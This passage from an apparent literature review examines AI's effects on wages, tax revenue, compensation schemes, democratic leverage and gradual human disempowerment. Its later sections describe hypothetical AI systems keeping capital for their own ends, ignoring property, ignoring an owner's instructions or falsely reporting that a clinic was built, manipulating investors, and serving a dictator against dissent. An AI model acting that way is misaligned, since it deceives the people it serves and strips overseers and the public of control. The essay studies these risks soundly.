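The winners' actual sacrifice would be larger, because they also have to pay for the extra machines out of their gain.

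Compensating displaced workers is hardest when AI displaces many of them but adds little output. For example, a system that costs almost as much as the clerk it replaces saves too little to make up for the clerk's lost pay. Faster growth makes compensation more affordable, though it may increase the number of people who need it.

Tabarrok (2026) replies in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that the 9 percent figure makes the problem look harder than it is. Over ten years, many accountants will retire and many young people will train as nurses instead of accountants, so fewer people will need compensation. When he extended the Anthropic model to ten years, only the modest scenario required a transfer to workers as a whole. But the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and over ten years robots might take the jobs of the builders and drivers whose raises offset the losses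 in his calculation.

### Whether governments could collect the money

Rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show how this source of revenue shrinks along with the labour share. In their model,

highest possible revenue from wage taxes (share of GDP) = *s* / (1 + *εs*),

where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5, wage taxes can raise at most 46 percent of GDP when the labour share is 60 percent. When it is 28 percent, they can raise just under 25 percent, about what the United States now collects from all its taxes, and only by taking 88 percent of every wage. Revenue could still rise in dollars if the economy had grown enough.

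Governments tax income from capital more lightly than wages. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes that the US government would collect about 15 cents of each extra dollar that AI brought to rich owners of capital, whereas the average federal tax rate for the richest fifth of households is 25.9 percent. In one scenario, AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth for 30 years and owners receive all the gains. Federal debt ends up lower by 49 percent of GDP. If the same households received part of the gains as wages, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP.

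Governments could raise taxes on capital, but companies can move capital abroad. A company can't easily relocate a finished data centre, but it can build the next one in another country. It can also shift profits abroad without moving its operations. Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion in profit in a country that taxes profits at 30 percent. If it transfers the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a country that charges 10 percent, and pays the subsidiary for using the model, its tax bill could fall from $3 billion to $1 billion. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that multinational companies already do this with other digital assets.

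Each country therefore has a reason to undercut the others. Dynan and colleagues conclude that unless governments coordinate, higher taxes on capital will raise less money and do more harm to growth. This seriously limits what one country could do alone, but that country could still tax land, which can't move, and sales to customers, most of whom won't leave.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing land, radio frequencies, satellite orbits and other things whose supply is fixed, since a tax can't reduce it. The same reasoning applies to monopoly profits beyond what investors needed to earn, but such profits are hard to identify. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies, nine of which fail while the tenth becomes worth $12 billion. The successful company seems to have made an excess profit of $11 billion, but the investors as a group have made only $2 billion. If they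 had expected the government to take half of the $11 billion, they wouldn't have invested.

### Taxes on spending, capital and AI use

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes while AI is replacing workers but people still do most of the consuming. If savings earn 5 percent a year and the sales tax is 25 percent, a person with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today, or save the money and buy $84 worth next year. The reward for saving is still 5 percent, whereas a 50 percent tax on investment returns would cut it to 2.5 percent. A consumption tax therefore applies to the wealth of the rich when they spend it, without discouraging them from investing it first.

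Replacing every US tax with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. At high rates, people have more reason to evade the tax or do things for themselves instead of paying others. Poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so the tax hits them harder unless the government gives the money back. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government does this by making an equal payment to everyone.

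Tabarrok suggests compensating workers by replacing payroll taxes, which raise about 6 percent of GDP, with a consumption tax. If the labour share is 45 percent and workers do 45 percent of the spending, shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP leaves them better off by 2.75 percent of GDP. He expects the two shares to match in the long run. Until then, workers' share of spending is probably higher than their share of income. If they spend 80 percent of their income and owners spend 20 percent, as in the earlier example of falling demand, workers do 77 percent of the spending and gain only about 1.2 percent of GDP. People without jobs would gain nothing from lower payroll taxes and would still pay the consumption tax, so they would need payments as well, as Tabarrok accepts.

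A tax on capital also reaches profits that owners reinvest. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey by Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka, favours such taxes more strongly than Korinek and Lockwood do. It argues that after full automation, software will be easy to copy, while the computers and robots that run it will stay scarce and earn nearly all income. Only policies that reach ownership of this hardware or the income from it would then permanently reduce inequality. But the survey deliberately leaves savings decisions out of its framework, so it can't show how much a capital tax would slow growth.

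Another proposal is to tax tokens, the small pieces of text and other data that AI models process. Irwin and colleagues would add a surcharge, such as 10 percent, to what customers pay for AI. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would receive revenue too. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US bill that would spend the revenue from such a tax on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

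Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt AI that businesses use, to avoid discouraging investment. The tax would then miss much of AI's use and wouldn't discourage a company from replacing its clerks with AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that taxing profits wouldn't change the company's decision either. If automation raises a company's profit from $10 million to $12 million, a 50 percent tax leaves it with $6 million instead of $5 million, so automating is still more profitable. A charge on each automated task could change the decision, but officials would have to define automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites earlier research that found such taxes hard to define, administer and justify.

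A token tax might also stop raising much money. Growiec and his co-authors expect AI software to become so plentiful that it earns a shrinking share of income, even if people use far more of it. If spending on AI services fell from 10 percent of GDP to 1 percent, a 10 percent tax on that spending would raise 0.1 percent of GDP instead of 1 percent.

### Public ownership and basic income

Governments could also take shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to hand over half of their stock. He estimates that the resulting fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and could pay out 5 percent a year, or more than $1,000 per American, according to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026).

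Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the tax would probably lower the share prices that the $7 trillion estimate relies on. It also points out that the bill covers companies such as Tesla and Dell, which shows how hard it is to define an AI company. Investors would have less reason to fund new companies, because any that reached the threshold would also lose half their stock. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* says the bill has virtually no chance of passing. Norway's public fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns at most 10 percent of any listed company.

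Smaller stakes would have some advantages over taxes. Dynan and colleagues note that companies work hard to reduce their taxes but usually want to increase what they pay shareholders. A new majority in Congress could also cut a tax rate more easily than it could give away the public's shares. And the payments would rise automatically if AI turned out to be very profitable, a feature Korinek and Lockwood compare to insurance. Governments would get the most from this insurance by buying before share prices reflected AI's success. But if they borrowed to buy the shares and AI proved less profitable than expected, taxpayers would bear the losses.

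Universal basic capital would give each person their own stake in capital. Growiec and his co-authors say that people must not be able to sell these stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) predicts that even an ambitious programme would take several decades to spread ownership widely, which would be too late to help an accountant who loses their job in 2029.

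A basic income could start much sooner, but it would still need a tax or a fund to pay for it. Dynan and colleagues estimate that giving every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, about 17 percent of US GDP in 2024. A public fund that paid out 5 percent a year would need to be worth more than $100 trillion to cover that, about 15 times as much as the one Sanders proposes. After ten years of 10 percent annual growth, the same payment would cost only about 7 percent of GDP, but people who relied on it would fall further behind everyone else unless governments raised it as the economy grew.

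### If AI systems keep the income

These policies depend on the income from AI reaching people, who then spend it or pay tax on it. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems own the capital and use its output for their own purposes. Consumption taxes would then raise little, because people would consume little of that output, and governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

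Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI-owned capital to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose AI systems own $100 trillion of capital, which grows to $120 trillion in a year after subtracting what the systems use for themselves. A 4 percent tax would collect $4.8 trillion and leave $115.2 trillion to grow. A 20 percent tax would collect $24 trillion but leave only $96 trillion. If the capital kept growing by 20 percent a year before tax, the 4 percent tax would raise more each year from the tenth year onwards.

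In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4 percent a year. If people cared more about keeping consumption even over time, they would want to enjoy more of their much richer future now, and the best rate in an economy growing this fast would be about 11 percent.

This solution requires AI systems to obey tax laws even while controlling nearly all of the economy's capital. Growiec and his co-authors are less hopeful. In one of their scenarios, AI systems respect human property but accumulate capital much faster than people do, so the human share of the economy falls towards zero. Inequality among people might fall at the same time, because the richest would no longer own the fastest-growing part of the economy. For any one country's population, the effect is the same as if foreigners owned the AI. If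 AI systems stopped respecting human property altogether, they would decide how much income people received, whatever the tax policy.

### Whether the losers would be paid

Even if there is enough money and governments can collect it, past experience gives workers little reason to expect compensation. Korinek and colleagues find no precedent for transfers of 9 percent of GDP in response to technological change. They add that workers displaced by past shocks, such as Chinese imports, mostly received no such compensation.

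The United States had a programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962, paid for retraining and offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. If they took a lower-paid job, it made up half the difference in pay for up to two years, subject to a cap. According to AI Frontiers, the wage insurance raised recipients' chances of employment by 8 to 17 percent and largely paid for itself. But Congress let the programme lapse, and people who lost their jobs after June 2022 can't use it. Relative to GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and job-search help as the average advanced economy.

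A programme for people who lose out because of AI would be harder to run. Dynan and colleagues point out that officials would struggle to tell whether AI or something else had caused a person to lose their job. Paying everyone who had lost a job would avoid this problem but cost more. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) examines taxing workers who gain from AI to compensate those who lose, and finds that the necessary rate depends on how productive AI is. Legislators would therefore have to keep revising the rate as the technology improved.

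There is some evidence that taxes and transfers could share the gains. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments created the welfare state, the modern income tax and value-added taxes in response to major economic changes, though sometimes belatedly. Social Security and Medicare show that a democracy can sustain very large transfers for decades. But Dynan and colleagues attribute much of these programs' political support to the belief that retired people have earned the benefits by working. People who never found a job in an AI economy couldn't make that claim. In a survey they cite of 12,000 Americans, 39 percent said that if machines did nearly all paid work, they would prefer guaranteed public jobs, while 31 percent preferred a monthly payment to every adult.

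Tabarrok offers two examples of governments finding large sums quickly. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery. The US example shows that a government can act fast in an emergency, but those benefits were temporary, while displaced workers might need support for the rest of their lives. The British payments were a single settlement with wealthy and well-connected owners, and the people they had enslaved received nothing, so this example is poor evidence that governments would compensate workers who had lost their bargaining power.

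## Whether people keep political power when their work is not needed

An AI economy might easily afford to compensate the people who lose out, but somebody with power would have to choose to do it. Several writers argue that the powerful would have less reason to do so once they stopped needing other people's work:

1. Rulers and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need their work, taxes and military service.
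2. AI could do the work, bring in the tax revenue and do the fighting instead.
3. Rulers and companies would therefore have less reason to serve ordinary people, even in a very rich society.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike would cost it $5 billion in wage taxes and shut down most companies. If AI did most of the work and wage taxes raised only $10 billion a year, the same strike would cost less than $1 billion, and most companies would stay open. The strikers could still vote, but they would have lost their main way of putting pressure on the government between elections.

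The argument shows only that one incentive to serve people would weaken. People would be worse off only if the other reasons to serve them, such as elections, laws and kindness, were not enough on their own.

### Who has made the argument

In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), Garfinkel suggests that industrialisation may have helped democracy spread and that automation could reverse this. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine discusses why modern states treat their people so much better than feudal ones did. This is partly because moral ideas changed and countries became rich enough to help the poor, but also because governments that wanted to be powerful needed educated workers, scientists and prosperous customers. AI would make helping people even more affordable, but governments would no longer depend on them for power.

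Like Trammell and Patel, Laine worries mainly that people without capital would lose their chance to rise. Poverty worries Laine less, because a rich enough state could pay everyone a basic income. At present, talent is hard to buy. The Wright brothers, for example, ran a bicycle shop and beat a well-funded rival to powered flight. If AI could do such work, anyone with enough money could run thousands of copies of the best inventor, so those who were already rich would keep winning. This argument is the weakest part of the essay, because cheap AI inventors would also help a newcomer with little money. The advantage of the rich would depend on how much better the most expensive AI was than the cheapest.

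Luke Drago and Laine developed the idea into a longer series, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Their main addition is a comparison with countries that depend on oil or minerals. Many such countries have poor populations and bad governments, a pattern known as the resource curse. A government funded by oil or minerals gains little by making its people more productive. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect. Parents might still want human teachers, for instance, but a government that did not need skilled workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

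Another argument is that competition between countries would put those that spend more on their people at a disadvantage. Suppose two rival economies start out equal. One grows by 12 percent a year, while the other spends more on its people and grows by 10 percent. After 30 years, the first is about 70 percent larger and can probably afford a much stronger army.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei describes democracy as "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the whole population. He fears that without this need, a few very rich people could control government policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2 percent of US GDP, and Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, was already a larger share when Amodei wrote.

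The power to strike could pass from workers to AI companies. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that if a few companies supplied most of a country's cognitive work, they could bring the country to a halt by cutting off access to their models. This is part of an unlikely worst case he describes, and it would not happen if many companies sold equally good AI.

### Why elites shared the vote

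If rulers serve people because they need something from them, the history of voting rights should show this. In the nineteenth century, rich minorities in several European countries gave the vote to poorer people, even though the new voters could be expected to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich did this mainly to prevent revolution. The British prime minister Earl Grey told parliament "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow" when he introduced electoral reform in 1831, after years of riots.

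Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why the rich didn't simply pay the poor to stay calm. Suppose each poor household would receive $1,000 a year if the poor could vote, and that a revolution would be worth $500 a year to it. Without the vote, the rich pay the $1,000 only in years when a revolution is possible:

| How often the poor can threaten revolution | Average payment without the vote | What the rich have to do |
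|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 10 | about $100 a year | Share the vote |
| 9 years in 10 | about $900 a year | Keep paying |

When the threat is temporary, the poor know that the payments will stop once it passes, so only a lasting change in who holds power will satisfy them. When the threat is almost constant, they can trust the rich to keep paying. This could explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state decades before full democracy in 1919. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected the formal proposition behind this result, so the general reasoning is more reliable than the exact dividing line between the two cases.

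Acemoglu and Robinson also consider three rival explanations:

- **Changing values.** The Enlightenment may have persuaded elites that excluding most people was unjust. But its ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, long before Sweden and Germany became democracies.
- **Competition between parties.** Politicians may have wanted grateful new voters. But when Britain's Conservatives passed the 1867 reform, the electorate grew by 145 percent in the towns and only 45 percent in the counties, where they were strongest. They lost the next election.
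- **The middle class.** It may have wanted the workers' help in taxing the rich. But many middle-class politicians opposed votes for workers because they expected to pay the taxes themselves.

Historians' accounts of four countries can't settle the matter, since riots and new ideas often arrived together. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen tested the theory that the threat of revolution leads to reform on a larger sample of European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat in each country by revolutionary events in its neighbours, which are less likely to result from the country's own reforms. They find strong support for the theory, some evidence that wars led to reform, and little support for theories that credit economic modernisation.

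Revolutions abroad sometimes led governments to introduce democratic reforms. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands did so after the 1848 uprisings in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But Democratic Audit also notes that many large demonstrations brought no obvious reform.

This history only partly supports the first premise. Evidence from wars suggests that rulers rewarded people for military service, and strikes helped bring about Sweden's 1909 reform. But the strongest evidence concerns rulers' fear of revolt, and office workers and builders who lost their jobs to AI could still revolt and would have more time to do so.

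People whose work is not needed would lose political power only if rulers could also put down a revolt without human help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators now rely on supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that AI loyal to a dictator could do this work. Carvalho adds that governments could use AI to find and suppress dissent, while virtual entertainment kept people too distracted to protest. Automating soldiers, police and officials could therefore affect people's political leverage more than automating everyone else.

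People who posed little threat have also gained the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute British women's suffrage mainly to changing values, since the suffragettes' protests never came close to a revolution. They add that women's votes did little to move income from rich to poor, so those in power had less selfish reason to oppose them. This offers some hope for an AI economy, in which owners might be able to keep everyone comfortable with a small share of their gains.

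### What oil did to democracy

Oil states are a more direct test, because their governments already get much of their income without needing many workers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross found some evidence for three explanations: governments used oil money to keep taxes low and buy support, they spent it on security forces, and fewer people moved into the industrial and service jobs in which workers tend to organise.

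Comparing countries can be misleading, however. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when it discovered oil in 1938, so oil can't be the whole reason it is less democratic than Denmark. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore looked at changes within each country over time, using data that in some cases go back to the nineteenth century. They also compared oil producers with similar countries that had little oil, to estimate how the producers would have developed without it. They found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made countries less democratic, and some of their results suggested it made them more so.

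Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appears only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit, but many governments later took over their oil industries. If this is right, the danger comes when a government receives the money directly. Public ownership of AI could then make a government less dependent on its taxpayers, unless the law sent the income straight to citizens.

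Oil states also differ greatly from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. These figures are hard to reconcile with Irwin and colleagues' claim that most people in oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty.

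The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who faced one, as Oman's did, built welfare states, while those who felt safe kept the money. This matches the history of the vote and again suggests that rulers respond to danger at least as much as to their need for workers. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because surveillance and autonomous drones could remove the danger to rulers.

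Norway shows that a country can live well off its resources. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But it had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

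This is better news for people in rich democracies than the phrase "intelligence curse" implies, since most of them live under institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's. But AI could strain those institutions more than oil did. Governments with oil income still needed people to staff their offices and armies. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia is trying to do this and has loosened some restrictions on women as part of the effort.

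Government revenue could provide an early warning that people are losing political power. Company taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine would consider it a warning sign if AI pushed this figure towards the share oil provides in Norway (about 30 percent) or Saudi Arabia (75 percent). The measure has limits, since Norway is one of the world's best-governed countries despite its reliance on oil revenue.

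### Why people might keep their power anyway

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that even if AI systems came to control much of the economy, people could still vote to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that voting would achieve much, quoting the economic historian Karl Polanyi's view that American voters were "powerless against owners" because the constitution protected private property so strongly.

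British history suggests that voters can do more than that. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, as governments introduced pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Laine would attribute much of the rise in schooling to industry's need for skilled workers, while Acemoglu and Robinson credit the vote. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, voters might keep such benefits after employers stopped needing them. Both causes were present, so we can't separate their effects with this evidence.

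Pensioners are a better test, because they keep their political influence after they stop working. The United States has kept up Social Security and Medicare despite competing with countries that spend less on older people. This weakens the claim that rivalry between states would soon end all support for people who don't work. But pensioners have allies among workers, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. In a fully automated economy, the people who needed support would be a large majority, unlike pensioners today, but the money would come mainly from a small group of owners. Those owners would have a strong reason to resist and plenty of money to spend on resisting.

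Courts and constitutions could also protect people, but they depend on officials and soldiers obeying the law. If a president ordered the army to ignore an election result, thousands of people would have to obey, and many might refuse. An automated army would remove this safeguard unless its designers made it refuse unlawful orders. Laine is unsure whether AI would make coups easier overall. Fewer people would have to cooperate, but a government could build tighter controls into its weapons than it can impose on soldiers.

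Finally, AI might make citizens more powerful. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* suggests that AI could set out a wide range of policies for citizens to debate and vote on directly. People without jobs would also have more time for politics. Drago and Laine like the idea of using AI to help people cooperate, but they expect AI to replace workers before the technology and institutions for such cooperation are ready.

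### What people would have to secure in advance

Some of these protections depend on people acting while their work is still needed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the poor don't trust payments that the rich can stop once the threat of revolution has passed, so they demand a lasting share of power. Workers today could reason the same way, since a basic income that parliament can cancel next year is a weaker guarantee than a constitutional right or company shares they already own.

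Acemoglu and Robinson assume that elites can't take the vote back once they have given it, arguing that this is difficult after political parties have formed. But France gave all men the vote after the 1848 revolution, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup the following year. That democracy was only two years old, so it is a poor guide to how long an established one would last. Even so, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that voting rights last, their theory is not evidence that those rights would survive the loss of the threats that won them.

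The different protections would have to be in place at different times:

| Protection | What people would need to do before their work loses its value |
|---|---|
| Voting rights in established democracies | Defend the rights they have |
| Voting rights elsewhere | Win them while rulers still need workers, soldiers and officials |
| Courts | Decide which orders automated police and soldiers must refuse |
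| Public payments or ownership | Pass the laws while voters still have other forms of pressure |
| AI that helps citizens organise | Make sure that no government or company controls access to it |

Most of the world is in the second row of the table. By Laine's figures, only about 13 percent of people live in liberal democracies. Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce taxes on AI use before they lose the incentive to do so, for the reason given in the fourth row.

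Drago and Laine also want to keep people's work valuable for longer. They favour AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, and they want many people to own and control it. They compare this with the personal computer, which put machines once reserved for large organisations into ordinary homes. Spreading powerful AI widely also gives it to criminals and terrorists, so Drago and Laine want governments to pay for defences such as better pandemic detection and more secure software. Without these defences, they expect a disaster to frighten the public into letting one authority control all advanced AI, which would concentrate power even more.

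One reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that AI able to run the entire economy would already be dangerously capable, and that the greater worry is whether anyone could control it. Drago and Laine expect AI to improve more gradually, a shortage of capable robots to slow its effect on the physical world, and several countries and companies to compete throughout. In that case, people could control AI for a long period after most of the population had lost its economic leverage. If AI improved much faster, that period might be very short.

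## How people could lose control of a growing economy

If most people lost their economic leverage, a few owners and officials might still be in charge. Some researchers expect these owners and officials to lose control too, because AI systems would gradually take over the decisions that shape the economy. This could happen without anyone planning it, even as the economy kept growing.

### A test of control

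People control an economy to the extent that a change in what they want changes what it produces. If the families in a town stop wanting white bread and ask for rye, the bakery soon bakes more rye, because otherwise it would lose customers. If the bakery kept baking the same loaves whatever anyone asked for, the families would have no control over it, even if the bread were free and delicious.

Control comes in degrees. If Americans wanted to move $100 billion a year from data centres to hospitals, and spending on hospitals rose by only $20 billion, they would have some control but not much.

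Owning assets, being rich and holding office usually give a person control, but none of them guarantees it. A child who inherits a company owns it while trustees run it. A millionaire in a besieged city can't get anyone to build a car. A defence minister whose troops ignore orders holds office but doesn't control the troops. Someone with no savings and no office still has a little control through shopping and voting.

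People can also control things they don't operate themselves, as a taxi passenger does by naming the destination. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

The test could give the wrong result if AI became very good at persuasion. AI could then make people want whatever the economy was already producing, and they would seem to be getting what they asked for. The test therefore has to cover what would happen if people changed their minds for reasons of their own.

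### An owner whose wealth AI manages

Suppose a retired dentist owns $10 million of shares. An AI system chooses her investments and votes for her at shareholder meetings, and she never looks at the account. She makes none of these decisions, but she may still have control. If she told the system to sell her casino shares and pay for a clinic, and the clinic opened, her wishes would still affect what the economy produces.

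She has lost control if the system ignores her instructions, or reports that the clinic is treating patients when nobody has built it. Her account might show the same balance whether or not she has control. She could also lose control without being deceived, if her investments became so complicated that she didn't know what to ask for, or if each instruction reduced her returns so much that she stopped giving them.

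A saver with an index fund has already handed over most decisions about how their money is used. But people still run the companies in the fund, and most of what those companies make ends up with human customers. If AI replaced the managers and many of the customers, the saver's instructions would be one of the few human influences left on that money.

### How the idea developed

*Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) imagines AI replacing everyone involved in a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, the inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent buys the car to drive a child to football. The firm then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with AI, because each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw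 materials between other automated firms. Each step makes business sense, but by the end the firm no longer benefits anyone.

Alexander saw a problem with his own story. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones have to sell either to people or to companies that do, so every chain of sales should end with a human customer. But he could imagine the link to human customers failing by accident. A company that needs steel to make mining robots and a company that needs mining robots to make steel might end up trading only with each other. Or a hundred companies might stand between a mine and the final customer, and if each passed on 99 percent of what the customer wanted, only 37 percent would reach the mine. Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would arrive too suddenly for an economy to form around it.

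A reply from the same year, *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), points out that robots can't multiply without raw materials, so people who own the iron ore can stop them. The owners can do this if they want to, but a mine owner who sells to the highest bidder would supply the robots, and so would an AI system managing the mine for its owner.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained how people could lose control while keeping everything they own. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that are easy to measure. Increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real control over resources, and persuading them of something is easier than helping them find out whether it is true. Christiano expects investors to own shares in ever more profitable companies while automated advisers manipulate them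 into thinking their money has an effect. The dentist's imaginary clinic would be an example. His scenario assumes that developers fail to make AI do what people intend.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, blamed competition for the loss of control. In his main story, companies automate their management because those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too quickly for regulators to follow, while people enjoy cheap goods. By the time people understand what has happened, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

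Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies replace engineers before managers, and in another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, but the ending is the same. He concludes that competition would push the economy in this direction whichever company took each step, so repairing or switching off one AI system wouldn't help. Since he wrote all the versions, the shared ending illustrates his claim but isn't evidence for it.

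### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended these ideas to governments and culture. Their argument doesn't need a sudden jump in AI's abilities or AI systems that plot against people. It consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
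2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and shopping, and partly because they can't function without people's work and thinking.
3. If AI replaces people, both influences weaken.
4. Where an economy or a government already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to others. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for example, and the new law can make it richer.
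6. If all these systems drift away from what people want, humanity ends up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed itself.

The argument depends heavily on how much people's work has protected them so far. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and most consumers have money to spend because they have jobs. Workers can also refuse to do what they are asked. An industry that harms the public may struggle to hire good people, but it could easily use competent AI instead.

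Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make companies delegate more and more to AI. For example, one shipping firm might let AI buy space on container ships at once, while a rival makes a manager approve each purchase, which takes an hour. Because prices change every minute, the rival pays more and has to give up the approvals or lose customers. Employers also have to follow minimum-wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions when they hire people, but have few equivalent obligations when they use AI.

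Companies could let AI choose their suppliers, staff and investments, while AI recommendations guide what consumers buy. If one AI system orders a family's groceries and another decides what the supermarket stocks, hardly anyone chooses the food people eat. Their preferences then affect production only to the extent that the systems track them. Some AI systems might even own themselves and spend their earnings on their own goals.

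People would also have less reason to learn skills. Radiologists take many years to train, so a student who expects AI to read scans in ten years may choose another career, and a hospital may stop paying for the training. The hospital would then have to buy the AI because it couldn't find radiologists, even if the AI turned out worse than everyone expected. It would also have fewer people who could tell when the AI was wrong. Something similar could happen in programming if the recent fall in hiring of young people continues, because today's junior programmers would be the senior engineers checking AI's code in the 2030s.

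People might lose influence well before AI could run a company alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that workers will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI first. If these teams outperform people working without AI, but their output reflects the AI's values more than their human members' values, important work could drift away from what people value while people still do part of it.

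### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or get richer but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even their basic needs.

Both can happen while GDP rises. Suppose people direct 99 percent of all spending today and AI systems direct 1 percent for purposes of their own. Spending that people direct grows by 3 percent a year, and spending that AI directs grows by 20 percent:

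| Years from now | Spending people direct (total today = 100) | Spending AI directs | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 179 | 38 | 82% |
| 30 | 240 | 237 | 50% |
| 50 | 434 | 9,100 | 5% |

After 50 years, people spend more than four times as much as they do now, and the economy is 95 times as large. People still control the 5 percent of the economy that serves them, but they can't redirect the rest. GDP doesn't distinguish the two parts, because it counts a new data centre as investment whether or not anybody has a use for what it computes.

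The same figures could mean absolute disempowerment if people and AI systems compete for something scarce. If the amount of land is fixed and both spend the same fraction of their money on it, people's share falls from 99 percent to 5 percent. They could afford only about a twentieth of the land they use now, despite having four times as much money. Better farming might make up for some of the loss, and manufactured goods could be cheaper than ever.

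Kulveit and colleagues describe other ways people could become poor in a rich economy. Companies might stop maintaining the supply chains for food and medicine because AI customers paid more for other things. Entertainment and pleasant drugs might be nearly free while necessities became unaffordable. Markets might also move so fast that nobody could understand them well enough to regulate them.

Relative disempowerment may not feel like a loss to the people living through it, but it could still do harm. People who direct 5 percent of spending would have little say over pollution, land use or weapons, and little protection if relative disempowerment led to absolute disempowerment.

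### What economic models take for granted

In February 2026, Kulveit criticised economists for applying assumptions from today's economy to a world with AGI. Most models treat consumption as something people do, so they count higher consumption as a benefit to people. If AI systems owned capital and bought things for their own purposes, consumption could rise without anyone being better off.

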